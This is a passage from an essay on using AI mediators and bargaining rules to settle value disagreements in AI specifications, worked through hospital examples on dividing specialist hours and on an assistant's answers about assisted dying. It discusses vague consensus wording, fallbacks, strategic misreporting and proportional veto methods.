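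A purely practical agreement will also fail to cover new questions sooner for an AI system than for a committee, because patients will ask things that nobody anticipated, such as whether the procedure hurts or what the assistant would do in their place. People who share reasons can work out what their agreement implies for a new case, but these two camps would extend it in opposite directions. The specification could therefore include both sets of reasons alongside the agreed rules, and tell the assistant to refer a question to a clinician when the rules don't cover it and the two sets of reasons support different answers. That default would favor the objectors, who already preferred referral, so their opponents would have an incentive to get as many questions as possible written into the rules beforehand.

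## Conflicts of interest: does a shared statement settle who gets what?

In Dispute B, the two camps could agree on what the assistant should do while disagreeing about why. The clinics in Dispute A may instead agree on every principle and still have to decide how many of the 100 specialist hours each of them gets.

Suppose a mediator like the Habermas Machine collects opinions from both clinics and drafts this group statement:

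> Specialist hours should be shared fairly, according to need.

Both clinics endorse the shared statement. The rural staff are thinking of patients who arrive late and very sick, while the urban staff are thinking of how much a specialist can do for the people in their waiting room. The network adds the statement to the value specification, and the assistant has to start booking appointments.

"Need" could mean how many patients are waiting, how many cases are urgent, or how much treatment would help. Suppose the two waiting lists are equally long and 40% of the urgent cases are rural. As before, an hour does twice as much good at the urban clinic.

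| What "need" means | Rural hours | Urban hours | Rural gain over the fallback | Urban gain over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from treatment | 33 | 67 | 13 | 54 |
| Urgent cases | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Patients waiting | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

All three divisions fit the statement and leave both clinics better off than no agreement would. But the rural clinic gains more than twice as much from the last as from the first. If the clinics don't choose a division, a developer will when she writes the scheduling rules, or the model will, one booking at a time, based on how it learned to interpret "need" in training.

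Unlike a vague line about dignity, a vague line about hours will be tested in practice, because the clinics can count the hours they receive. After three months, the rural clinic will know whether it is getting 33 hours or 50, but by then it may be too late to do much about it. Both clinics stood to gain from a deal while 40 hours were going unused. Once the assistant is allocating all 100, one clinic can gain hours only if the other loses them.

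### An agreement on wording

Politicians have used this technique for a long time. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes a case from the assembly that wrote Italy's constitution in 1946 and 1947. The Christian Democrats wanted the text to declare marriage indissoluble, but the left-wing parties and some liberals opposed this. The Communist leader Palmiro Togliatti and the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro agreed to call the family a "natural society" and to leave indissolubility out. Both sides could accept the phrase because they didn't have to agree on what it meant.

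The compromise didn't last, and indissolubility returned in the final draft alongside the phrase "natural society". The deputies had agreed on a phrase but still had to settle the dispute by a vote, which removed indissolubility after twenty of them had demanded a secret ballot. Damele quotes the jurist Hans Kelsen, who wrote in 1939 that vague terms make a decision easier when interests are strongly opposed, but that the agreement can be "only an illusion", which people discover when they apply the rule.

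### Do AI mediators favour vague statements?

A draft that gives the rural clinic 40 hours gives somebody a reason to vote against it, while a draft about fairness doesn't. A system that picks the draft people are most likely to endorse could therefore choose one that leaves out the number, even though nobody designed the system to avoid specifics.

The evidence for this is mixed. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's statements for small groups were informative, though they warned that large groups might get bland ones. For *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. They used bridging-based ranking to find participants' statements that had support on every side, and a language model to combine these into collective statements.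 At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the final texts, which included joint demands to world leaders. That is impressive during a war, even among people who had already chosen to work for peace. But Konya and colleagues note that people agree more easily on abstract or inoffensive statements than on concrete ones, and they want better ways to measure concreteness.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) is the most direct test of whether vague statements win agreement. It scores the ambiguity of statements from Polis and from the Habermas Machine experiments. For Polis, it compares ambiguity with a bridging score, which is the agreement rate in whichever of two opposed groups agrees less. For the Habermas Machine, it ranks the statements on each question by ambiguity and looks at how participants rated them on a seven-point scale. In both datasets,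 highly ambiguous statements failed to win over the people who were initially opposed. In the Habermas Machine data, they also made the initial supporters less enthusiastic. This makes it less likely that a vague line about dignity would have won easily in Dispute B.

Dispute A may be different, because the alternatives to a vague statement are worse. On a question of public policy, a clear and well-argued proposal can attract people from both sides, but a clear proposal about hours contains a number, and a number that pleases one clinic will annoy the other. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so a lukewarm first choice counts as much as an enthusiastic one. A vague draft can therefore win with only weak support, as long as each side prefers it to a number that favours its rival. To find out whether vague drafts do win in such disputes, researchers would need to have groups divide something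 fixed instead of discussing public policy.

### Asking for more detail

Some designers already try to prevent vagueness. *Agora* (2026) presents a tool that teaches people to find consensus and assesses a statement's quality separately from its popularity. The scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. A language model also scores each statement from 0 to 100 on several criteria, including how concrete and testable its recommendations are, so "according to need" would presumably score poorly.

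*Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that instructs its model to take a single clear stance and to make the level of detail "VERY HIGH". The designers also set minimum lengths to make sure the statements were meaningful, so they evidently didn't expect the model to write meaningful statements without such requirements. But the system writes each statement for a group it has already selected, and it produces several statements rather than one. If it grouped the staff by clinic, the hospital network would probably get a detailed rural statement and a detailed urban one. Together they would describe the conflict accurately, but the network would still have to decide how to divide the hours.

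The Habermas Machine could also consider only drafts that specify how many hours each clinic gets. Suppose three of its five participants work at the urban clinic and two at the rural one, and everyone wants as many hours as possible for their own clinic. The draft that gives the urban clinic the most hours then beats every other draft by 3 votes to 2. The statement would be clear, but the division of hours would depend on which clinic had more people in the group.

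A better use of AI might be to identify what the statement leaves undecided, so that the clinics can settle it themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest training a language model to criticise group statements, and cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Such a model could check how many hours each draft gives each clinic. If a draft allows any number from 33 to 50, the clinics still have to agree on one.

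### Why bridging doesn't find a division

Bridging-based ranking rewards statements that both clinics support, but when the total is fixed, whatever raises support in one clinic tends to lower it in the other. Suppose the staff vote on the shared statement and on three specific divisions. The table scores the results by the minimum, as Remesh does, by the product, as Polis does, and by the note term from Community Notes, using the earlier example's global mean of 0.2:

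| Statement | Rural agreement | Urban agreement | Minimum | Product | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 rural hours | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 40 rural hours | 45% | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50 rural hours | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share fairly, according to need | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The vague statement wins under all three methods. If the network allowed only statements with a number, Polis and Remesh would both choose 40 hours, although most of the rural staff reject it. The Community Notes method, which adds the two sides' support, would give all three divisions the same score, because each one gains on one side exactly what it loses on the other. No division would reach the 0.40 that a note needs.

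I made up these percentages, and the vague statement might do worse in practice, as the ambiguity study suggests. But the specific divisions would also have problems under other assumptions. If people approve of any division that is better than their clinic's fallback, every division between 20 and 60 rural hours gets full support from both clinics, so 21 and 59 hours rank equally. If they approve only of what they think they are owed, and the rural staff think they are owed 50 hours and the urban staff 67, no division of 100 hours can satisfy both.

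*Bridging Systems* (2023) argues for wider use of bridging, but concedes that its formal account omits material sources of division, such as economic inequality, and leaves open when bridging is appropriate. In Dispute A, bridging could help find principles that both clinics accept, but it is a poor way to choose the number.

### Interests presented as principles

The clinics probably wouldn't describe Dispute A as a fight over hours. Jon Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), observes that groups pursuing their own interests tend to argue in public for impartial values. Large parties say they favour majority voting for the sake of stable government, and small parties say they favour proportional representation for the sake of democracy. At the 1787 convention that wrote the United States constitution, small and large states both appealed to equality,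 but the small states meant equal influence for every state and the large ones meant equal influence for every voter.

An AI mediator that works from written opinions could easily miss that each clinic's principle would also give it more hours, since that might not appear anywhere in the text. The mediator would read that the rural clinic cares about access and the urban clinic cares about doing the most good, and write a paragraph balancing access against benefit.

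But Elster thinks some appeals to principle are sincere. If nobody ever cared about the public interest, he points out, nobody would gain by invoking it. Pretending can also have good effects, which *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. Damele explains that even selfish speakers end up having to use arguments that apply to everyone. Once the urban clinic has argued that hours should go where they do the most good, it will struggle to say the opposite next year if new records favour the rural clinic. A written specification that includes the clinics' reasons would make such a reversal easier to notice.

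Whether the discussion is public also matters. According to Elster, closed meetings push people to bargain openly over their interests, because they have less need to sound public-spirited, but also make it easier for them to change their minds. Public debate hides the bargaining and encourages stubbornness and grandstanding. The Philadelphia delegates, who met in secret, produced both hard bargains and some excellent arguments. Elster finds neither in the French assembly of 1789, which met in public. The Habermas Machine keeps opinions private, so the clinics might be franker about what they want, but they would be talking to a machine rather than to each other, and neither could make the other an offer.

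### Can bargaining be part of deliberation?

Some political scientists make the deeper objection that deliberative designs try to remove power from politics. A temporary group of citizens is supposed to set aside its interests, reason its way to an answer and disband. Real politics takes place between lasting groups that compete repeatedly, and losers accept a result partly because they expect another chance. On this view, five people who endorse a sentence about need have settled very little, because they can't commit either clinic to anything and won't be there when the rural clinic asks for its hours.

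The reform of the kidney allocation system fits this objection quite well, because the people involved had a lot at stake and had to keep dealing with one another for years. But some lasting groups are stronger than others. Rural patients who live hours apart will find it harder to organise than specialists who work near each other, so letting bargaining power influence the decision again may not get the patients a better deal.

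The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, keeps the commitment to deliberation but drops the ban on self-interest. She argues that people will find it almost impossible to reach even a roughly fair settlement if they can't say what they want for themselves and question one another about it. She traces the ban partly to Habermas's early work, which lamented the public sphere's decline from reasoned debate into haggling between private interests. Mansbridge would judge a discussion partly by how well it clarifies conflicts, including those that no common good can resolve. The parties can then settle those conflicts by negotiating or voting. By that standard, the sentence about need failed because it hid a conflict, whereas a discussion that ended with "we disagree about whether need means urgency or numbers" would have partly succeeded.

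Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010), in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, go further and count some negotiation as deliberation. They accept integrative negotiation, in which the parties look for terms that benefit both, and "fully cooperative" negotiation. Their conditions for allowing self-interest include that nobody coerces anyone and that fairness constrains what each party seeks for itself. They treat the absence of coercion as an ideal that real talks can approach but never reach. They also think deliberation can work alongside methods that simply aggregate preferences, such as voting.

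An AI mediator seems best suited to integrative negotiation. Suppose 20 of the 100 hours fall on Fridays, when a bus brings in patients from outlying villages, so each Friday hour is worth 1.5 units to the rural clinic instead of 1. The urban clinic doesn't mind which days it gets. A mediator that asked both clinics about their timetables could give the rural clinic all the Fridays, making its 40 hours worth 50 units without leaving the urban clinic worse off. But the clinics might then argue over whether the rural clinic still needs 40 hours.

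Coercion is harder to deal with. A mediator can keep threats out of the text, but the urban clinic will still have the stronger fallback, and both clinics will know it. Rewriting everything in a neutral tone might even make threats more effective. Elster distinguishes a threat, which is about what the speaker will do, from a warning, which is about what will happen anyway, and notes that negotiators like to present threats as warnings. At the Philadelphia convention, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones "will find some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He added that he didn't mean to intimidate anyone and was only describing a natural consequence. A language model could easily turn "our specialists will refuse to travel" into "there may be risks to staff retention", which the rural clinic would find harder to object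 to.

A mediator can't make the clinics care about fairness either, but it can test whether they do. It could ask the urban clinic whether hours should still go where they do the most good if that were the rural clinic. If the urban clinic says no, it was using the principle only to ask for hours. The mediator would have to share the question and the answer with both clinics, which the Habermas Machine's caucus design doesn't allow.

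### What a bargain settles and what it assumes

The Nash division sets the clinics' hours at 40 and 60, figures the shared statement left out, and shows how much each clinic gains. Both can check these figures before they sign and count the hours afterwards. If the rural clinic thinks its gain is too small, it can object to a specific figure, and no developer has to decide later what "need" meant.

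However, the calculation takes the fallback as given. If the budget had let each clinic keep 30 hours, the Nash division would be 50–50. The urban clinic therefore gets ten of its hours because of a budget decision that nobody in the negotiations has had to defend.

A bargain can also benefit every party to it and still be unjust to people who aren't included. Elster notes that the United States Constitution was a deal between states that relied on slavery and states that relied on trade. Enslaved people had no part in the convention, and a calculation of each party's gain over its fallback would have left them out. In the hospital case, the parties are the two clinics, so the Nash product omits patients who can't get to either one.

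People sometimes decline to use an advantage. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers drafted the law for electing the assembly that would write a new constitution. Havel strongly preferred majority voting, which would have let his movement, Civil Forum, sweep the elections. Elster reports that the group chose proportional representation to prevent this, because it wanted every political tendency, including the Communists, in the first parliament. The urban clinic could likewise give up its advantage by agreeing to bargain as if each clinic had 30 hours to fall back on. It would lose ten hours by doing so, and the Nash rule gives it no reason to accept that loss.

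## Minorities, holdouts and false reports

Under the Nash rule, the urban clinic does better by exaggerating its advantage than by giving it up. If it reports a fallback of 60 hours instead of 40 and the network believes it, its share rises from 60 hours to 70. The rural clinic gets the rest, according to a simple formula:

rural hours = 50 + (rural fallback − urban fallback) / 2

Each extra hour of fallback a clinic claims is therefore worth half an hour in the settlement. The risk is that the two claims may add up to more than the hours available. If the rural clinic responded by claiming 50 hours, the claims would total 110, no division could satisfy both clinics, and they would be left with their real fallbacks of 20 and 40. If the claims total exactly 100, each clinic gets what it claimed, and neither can do better by changing its claim alone. This holds for claims of 25 and 75 as well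 as 40 and 60, so once both clinics exaggerate, the Nash rule no longer determines who gets what.

The network can check a claim about hours against the budget, but it can't check how much the nurse would mind having no assistant. When both camps in Dispute B rated that outcome 4 out of 10, the bargain gave the frank policy a 50% chance. If the objectors had rated it 5, the chance would have been 45%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position. A party that successfully pretends to have little to gain gets the same benefit.

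Holdouts become more likely as the number of parties grows. If each of 50 parties independently has a 95% chance of preferring a proposal to the fallback, the chance that all of them do is only 8%, and a single party that doesn't can block it. This veto protects small groups from losing what they have, but it also makes the fallback very hard to replace, which benefits the parties who prefer it.

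### Choosing the fallback

This year's budget determines the clinics' fallback, but a developer writing a value specification often has to choose one, because it isn't obvious what "no agreement" would mean. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including doing nothing, each party's worst outcome, and a "random dictator", where a lottery picks one party to decide.

Suppose each camp in Dispute B gives a score of 10 to its favourite policy, 0 to its opponents' favourite, and 7 to the compromise of explaining the law when asked. Each camp counts as one party, whatever its size.

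| Fallback | Supporters' rating | Objectors' rating | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: the assistant refers every question | 0 | 10 | Refer every question |
| No assistant | 4 | 4 | Explain the law |
| No assistant, if the objectors would be glad to lose it | 4 | 8 | 62% chance of explaining, 38% of referring |
| Equal shares: each camp sets the policy on half the wards | 5 | 5 | Explain the law |
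| Random dictator, if 80% of people want frank answers | 8 | 2 | 52% chance of frank answers, 48% of explaining |

Using the status quo as the outcome if talks fail gives a veto to the camp that likes it. Here the objectors have that veto, but the supporters would have it if the assistant had been answering every question for a year. A camp that hates the status quo can't gain leverage by threatening to end the talks, because the status quo would then continue.

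Using "no assistant" as the fallback removes that veto, but it helps anyone who would be happy to see the system go and weakens people who depend on it, such as rural patients with nobody else to ask. Equal shares give a small camp as much as a large one, while the random dictator gives each camp a chance in proportion to its size. In Dispute A, both equal shares and a coin toss for all 100 hours would give each clinic 50 hours on average. Neither clinic could then gain except at the other's expense, so choosing either fallback would settle the dispute before bargaining began.

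Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran into this problem when it built a tool that represents moral worldviews as delegates in a parliament. The delegates divide a budget among charitable projects, and by default, those who don't reach a deal each spend their own share as they like. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* reports that bargains then "happen somewhat rarely". For two delegates with $100 each to agree on a compromise project, both must prefer giving it $200 to giving their own favourite $100, so each has to think the compromise is at least half as good per dollar as their favourite. One of the tool's builders has reported that the results were very sensitive to the default, and that anyone happy with the default gained disproportionate power.

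Measuring from each party's worst outcome looks neutral, but it depends on which options are on the table. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is torn between two moral views and receives four applications:

| Application | Value if all sentient creatures count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
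| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the two views have equal weight and the rat study is left out, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and eradication has the largest product of gains (5 × 9 = 45). If the rat study is included, the first view's worst outcome falls to −50, and cash wins with 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Nobody would fund the rat study, but including it leads to a worse outcome for the view that rates it lowest. A party to a real negotiation could exploit this by proposing a dreadful option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, which would exclude the rat study.

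### Threats and missing seats

A party can also change the real fallback instead of lying about it. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations where threats matter. Suppose the urban clinic announces that if the talks fail, it will withdraw the staff who support specialist visits to the rural clinic. This would cut the rural fallback from 20 hours to 0 and the urban fallback from 40 to 35. By the formula above, the rural clinic's share drops from 40 hours to 32.5, even though nobody carries out the threat. In this dispute, a threat increases a clinic's share whenever carrying it out would take more hours from the other clinic than from itself, so both clinics have a reason to look for ways to hurt each other while losing little themselves.

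Ray and Vohra (2024) characterise a version of the Nash solution in which what a coalition could secure by itself limits the possible agreements but isn't subtracted from its members' payoffs the way a fallback is. If the network treated the urban clinic's claim to 60 hours as a minimum rather than a starting point, the claim would have no effect, because the original Nash division already gives the clinic 60. A claim to 70 would still increase its hours, so this approach reduces the reward for threats and false claims but doesn't eliminate it.

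Rethink Priorities asks whether delegates in a moral parliament should be allowed to extort one another and, if not, how a formal rule could forbid it. A hospital network could at least base the fallback, which applies if talks fail, on the situation at a set date before it announced the talks. That would make later threats pointless, but it would also preserve every advantage that existed on that date.

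People without a seat have no fallback to protect and no way to make threats. Suppose some patients are too ill to travel to either clinic and would benefit from home visits by specialists. Without a seat, they get no hours under the Nash division. If they become a third party with a fallback of zero, the three parties split the 40 unused hours equally, and the patients get about 13. The rural clinic then gets 33 hours and the urban clinic 53.

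A party can gain by getting a second seat. If the urban clinic registered its surgeons and physicians as separate parties, both wanting hours for the urban clinic, the urban gain would enter the Nash product twice, and the rural share would fall from 40 hours to about 33. Drawing up the list of parties therefore gives nearly as much influence as choosing the fallback.

### Bargaining between moral theories

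Giving the parties weights deals with the problem of duplicate seats. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use weights in a different setting, where one person is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories are the parties, and the weight of each is the person's credence in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. With two theories, she chooses the option that maximises

(gain for theory 1)^p₁ × (gain for theory 2)^p₂

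where p₁ and p₂ are her credences. Splitting a theory with a credence of 0.4 into two identical theories with 0.2 each changes nothing, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4. The urban clinic would likewise gain nothing from a second seat if it had to divide a fixed weight between the two.

Lying isn't a problem in this setting. Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's observation that theories aren't agents and so can't conceal what they prefer. The setting is therefore useful for seeing what the fallback does when every report is honest.

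A theory with a credence of 1% can sometimes win outright. In the hospital example, suppose 99% of the weight belongs to people who depend on the assistant and slightly prefer frank answers to referral. The other 1% belongs to objectors who are indifferent between a frank assistant and no assistant, which is the fallback. The Nash solution is referral if the majority would lose more than 99 times as much by going from referral to no assistant as by going from frank answers to referral.

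That may be less outrageous than it sounds, since the majority gives up very little compared with what it would lose if the talks failed. But it makes the concession only because it has so much to lose, and a majority that cared less about the assistant would get its way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss such results under the heading of fanaticism. They aren't sure that fanaticism is a fault, and they think bargaining is somewhat less prone to it than the main alternative, choosing the option with the highest average value across theories, weighted by credence.

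They are more troubled that the answer depends on how a person divides up her decisions. In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to helping homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, which scores 0 on average under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If she bargains over both together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. Similarly, if a hospital settled its disputes one at a time, this could prevent a minority from giving way on one issue to win on another that mattered more to it.

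In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of the weighted average. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

### A veto that grows with a group's size

Unlike a bargain, which gives even the smallest party a veto, the Schulze rule gives minorities none. If 51% of a group rank the same statement first, that statement wins, however much the other 49% dislike it. The Habermas Machine's drafts gave minorities some weight on average, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every discussion. They propose selecting a statement from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

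A coalition that makes up a share t of the people can block a statement if there is a set of other statements that

- every member of the coalition prefers to it, and
- makes up more than 1 − t of all the statements.

The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. With ten people and ten statements, three people can block a statement only if they all prefer the same eight others to it, because they need more than 70% of the statements. Two people need nine, so they can block only a statement that both rank last, and one person can't block any.

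Suppose the ten statements on assisted dying run from 1, under which the assistant refers every question, to 10, the frankest. Three objectors prefer lower numbers and seven supporters prefer higher ones. Under the Schulze rule, statement 10 wins because it beats every other statement by 7 votes to 3. Under the proportional veto, the three objectors can block a statement if they all prefer at least eight others to it, so they can block 9 and 10. The seven supporters need to prefer only four others, so they can block 1 to 6. That leaves 7 and 8 in the core, and both still favor the supporters, but less than statement 10 does.

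The same condition excludes the insult in Chooi and colleagues' example of 99 neutral statements and one insulting one. The neutral statements make up 99% of the total, so any coalition of more than 1% of the group, such as two people out of 100, can block the insult if its members prefer every neutral statement to it.

### The core depends on who writes the statements

A minority's power to block depends on which statements are available. If a language model added ten statements to the hospital's list, all franker than number 10, the objectors could block numbers 16 to 20 and the supporters could block everything up to 13, so the core would be 14 and 15. Both are franker than anything on the original list. Nobody's opinion would have changed, but the objectors would have used up their veto on the extreme statements.

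Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and see it as useful, because they can use the share of statements to measure how much influence each coalition deserves. But the source of the statements has to be broadly acceptable. They suggest a base model, which is a language model that developers haven't yet trained to behave in a particular way, or a model tuned for neutrality. Another option is to pick a random member of the group and write a statement from that person's perspective. The hospital could use this last option to keep the drafting model's tendencies from determining the outcome of Dispute B, but it would have to ensure that neither camp filled the list of members with its own supporters.

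Real groups can't rank every statement that a model might write, so Chooi and colleagues designed a method that uses samples:

1. A model drafts a batch of statements.
2. The system picks a person at random and removes the remaining statement that this person likes least.
3. The system repeats step 2 until one statement is left.

With high probability, the surviving statement is in an approximate version of the core, in which a coalition making up a share t of the people needs more than 1 − t + ε of the statements to block something. If ε is 0.1, a coalition of 30% needs over 80% of the statements instead of over 70%. The number of drafts required doesn't depend on the number of people, so a network with 50,000 staff would need no more drafts than one with 500.

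However, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 drafts, and almost as many questions, to guarantee an ε of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can make the same guarantee with a number that grows more slowly than 1/ε², apart from minor factors. Producing a suitable statement is much easier than identifying it. A batch of 16 drafts, as in the Habermas Machine, has at least an 81% chance of containing one at an ε of 0.1, if the drafts are independent samples from the chosen source.

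### How the voting rules and language models scored

In practice, small samples did well. Chooi and colleagues had a language model simulate 100 people with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all 100 statements as each person would. They then gave several selection methods a random 20 people and 20 statements. Each method's score is the smallest ε at which its chosen statement would be in the core for all 100, so lower is better and zero is perfect. These are the average scores on abortion, the topic closest to Dispute B:

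| Method | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that selects from the sample's core | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Schulze rule | 1.1% | – |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.7% | – |
| Statement picked at random | 6.1% | 17.5% |
| Language model told only the topic | 1.0% | 27.8% |
| Language model given the statements and rankings | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Language model given descriptions of the people | 0.3% | 10.7% |

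Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, because it can choose a statement that a fifth of people love and everyone else hates. The Schulze rule's score was over ten times that of the core-based rule, but still only about 1%. In this population, majority rule seldom chose a statement that a sizeable minority could have blocked. Its weakness is the outcomes it permits in bad cases, which are hard to see in an average. The comparison also favours the core-based rule, since the score measures exactly what that rule is designed to achieve.

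The language models wrote good compromise statements for a mixed population but poor ones for conservatives, which is a better reason for concern. Even when given the rankings, the model did slightly worse than chance on abortion. Chooi and colleagues had expected this kind of problem because developers train models to suit the general population. A hospital with many religious staff should still hold a vote if it lets a model write the compromise. The test used only simulated people, though, so it needs to be repeated with real ones.

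### Minorities that bridging overlooks

Polis gives a minority strong protection if its software detects the minority as a group, but hardly any otherwise. Suppose 100 people vote on a statement that everyone supports except the ten staff of the network's hospice. If Polis finds two groups of 50, with five hospice staff in each, its estimate of agreement is 46/52 in both groups, and the statement scores 0.78. That score would have put it in the public constitution of 2023, where the cut-off was 0.723. If Polis detects the hospice staff as a third group, their estimated agreement is 1/12 and the statement's score falls to 0.08.

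Chooi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the core covers every possible coalition, not just groups fixed beforehand. The ten hospice staff could block the statement without any software having to identify them as a group, but only if they all preferred the same 91 out of 100 statements to it. The core does not protect a minority whose members disagree about everything else or merely find the statement mediocre.

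Bridging also gives people a reason to pose as members of the other side. In the earlier Community Notes example, 18 people on one side rated a partisan note helpful and 2 on the other side rated it unhelpful. Its note term was 0.30, below the 0.40 it needed. Suppose a supporter of the note spends months rating other notes as the smaller side would, so that the algorithm places her on that side, and then rates this one helpful. The smaller side's average rises from 0 to 1/3 and the note term rises to about 0.47, so X would publish the note.

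Sabotage works similarly. Two infiltrators who rated the even-handed note unhelpful would lower its term from 0.55 to 0.36 and keep it off the site. In this example, the two sides count equally despite their different sizes, so each rating from the smaller side has nine times the influence of one from the larger side. An attacker would therefore gain more by putting fake accounts on the smaller side.

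The real system is harder to fool than these calculations suggest, because it pulls scores towards zero, leaves out some raters and re-estimates viewpoints as new ratings come in. Patient infiltrators could still pose as the other side by rating honestly most of the time. In Polis, coordinated voters could cast identical votes on everything, hoping that the software would treat them as a separate group with its own factor in the product.

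### Which rules reward lying?

Every rule covered here can reward a false report, but the lies differ in how much the liar has to know and what happens if the lie fails. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that doesn't involve chance and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting her preferences.

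Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Schulze rule. In the earlier vote among nine people, Answer won, though the three who ranked Explain first ranked Answer last. If those three had pretended to prefer Refer to Explain, Refer would have beaten each of the other policies by 5 votes to 4, and they would have got their second choice. But they would have needed a good idea of how the others were going to vote.

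People can also misuse vetoes. Suppose two people take turns to remove one of the three policies. From best to worst, the first ranks them Answer, Explain, Refer, and the second ranks them Explain, Answer, Refer. If both are honest, the first removes Refer, the second removes Answer, and Explain survives. If the first removes Explain instead, the second will remove Refer, leaving Answer, the first person's favourite. This trick would backfire if the second person were an objector, who would remove Answer and leave only Refer. When the system picks people at random, as in Chooi and colleagues' method, nobody can be sure who comes next.

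In bargaining, a party can gain from a lie without knowing much about the others. Overstating its fallback always shifts the result in its favour until the deal collapses, though using bigger numbers won't help, because scale doesn't affect the result under the Nash rule. A party can also gain by hiding its caution. The cautious party that got a third of the pie in an earlier example would have got half by claiming to value each slice equally.

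Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied bargaining in which two people dividing several goods can both lie about their utilities in this way. For a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, he identified outcomes from which neither person could gain by changing their lie. They include the divisions that two people with equal incomes would reach by buying the goods at market prices, based on their true preferences. This is somewhat reassuring, because many people would consider such a division fair. But he studied only lies about how much each person values the goods, so the result doesn't cover the urban clinic's claim to a fallback of 60 hours.

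These results come from theory and worked examples. Chooi and colleagues' simulated people all reported honestly, and the published experiments with the Habermas Machine didn't pay anyone to mislead it. The hospital network could test the effect of such an incentive by secretly offering a few participants a bonus if their group adopts a particular statement. For each rule it was considering, it could then compare the outcomes with those of groups that had no such participants.

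## Proposals that combine the two

A hospital network can use both bargaining and deliberation. The Habermas Machine already mixes the two to some extent, because it drafts statements from people's reasons and then counts people's rankings of those statements. Several newer systems mix them more closely. The network could also hold a discussion, then a negotiation, then a vote.

### Choosing each word with a welfare function

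Most systems that write group statements apply a vote or a welfare function only after a language model has finished its drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this gives the model control of the agenda, since the group can choose only from what the model wrote. They instead apply the welfare function while the model writes.

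They treat writing as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. The situation is the text so far, and the choice is the next token. Each member has a stand-in, a language model with her written opinion in its prompt. Her reward for a token is the logarithm of the probability that her stand-in gives it. Her utility is the sum of these rewards, which equals the logarithm of the probability that her stand-in would have written the whole statement.

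Suppose a statement on Dispute B begins "When patients ask about assisted dying, the assistant should", and the system has to pick the next word:

| Next word | Probability from a supporter's stand-in | Probability from the nurse's stand-in | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| explain | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| refer | 5% | 60% | 5% |

"Refer" has the highest average probability. To write a single statement, however, Blair and Larson maximise the utility of the worst-off member, which favours "explain". A good word can still lead to a bad sentence, so one version of their method, beam search, keeps several partial statements, extends each one and retains those with the highest utility for the worst-off member. Another version looks a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one. This should make hedged statements less likely, because looking ahead can find a controversial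 opening that a later qualification makes acceptable.

Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee for a lottery over statements, not for any single statement. The lottery's probabilities maximise Nash welfare, the product of the members' expected utilities. This puts it in the ex-ante core, so no coalition could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to other statements. Suppose three of five members want the assistant to answer every question, two want it to refer every question, and each gets a utility of 1 from their favourite policy and 0 from the other. The lottery then gives the first policy a 60% chance and the second 40%. If the system always chose the first policy, the two objectors could block that result, because their share of the probability would get them their favourite 40% of the time. If a compromise gave all five a utility of 0.7,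 the lottery would always choose it.

The nurse has the same reasons to refuse this lottery as she had to refuse a coin toss. The lottery is also hard to compute, because even with only two candidate tokens at each step, there are over a thousand trillion possible statements of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing whole blocks of tokens, but the guarantee then covers only the remaining statements, and they prove that there is no limit to how much Nash welfare this can lose. They tested the guarantee with invented members and 81 possible sequences.

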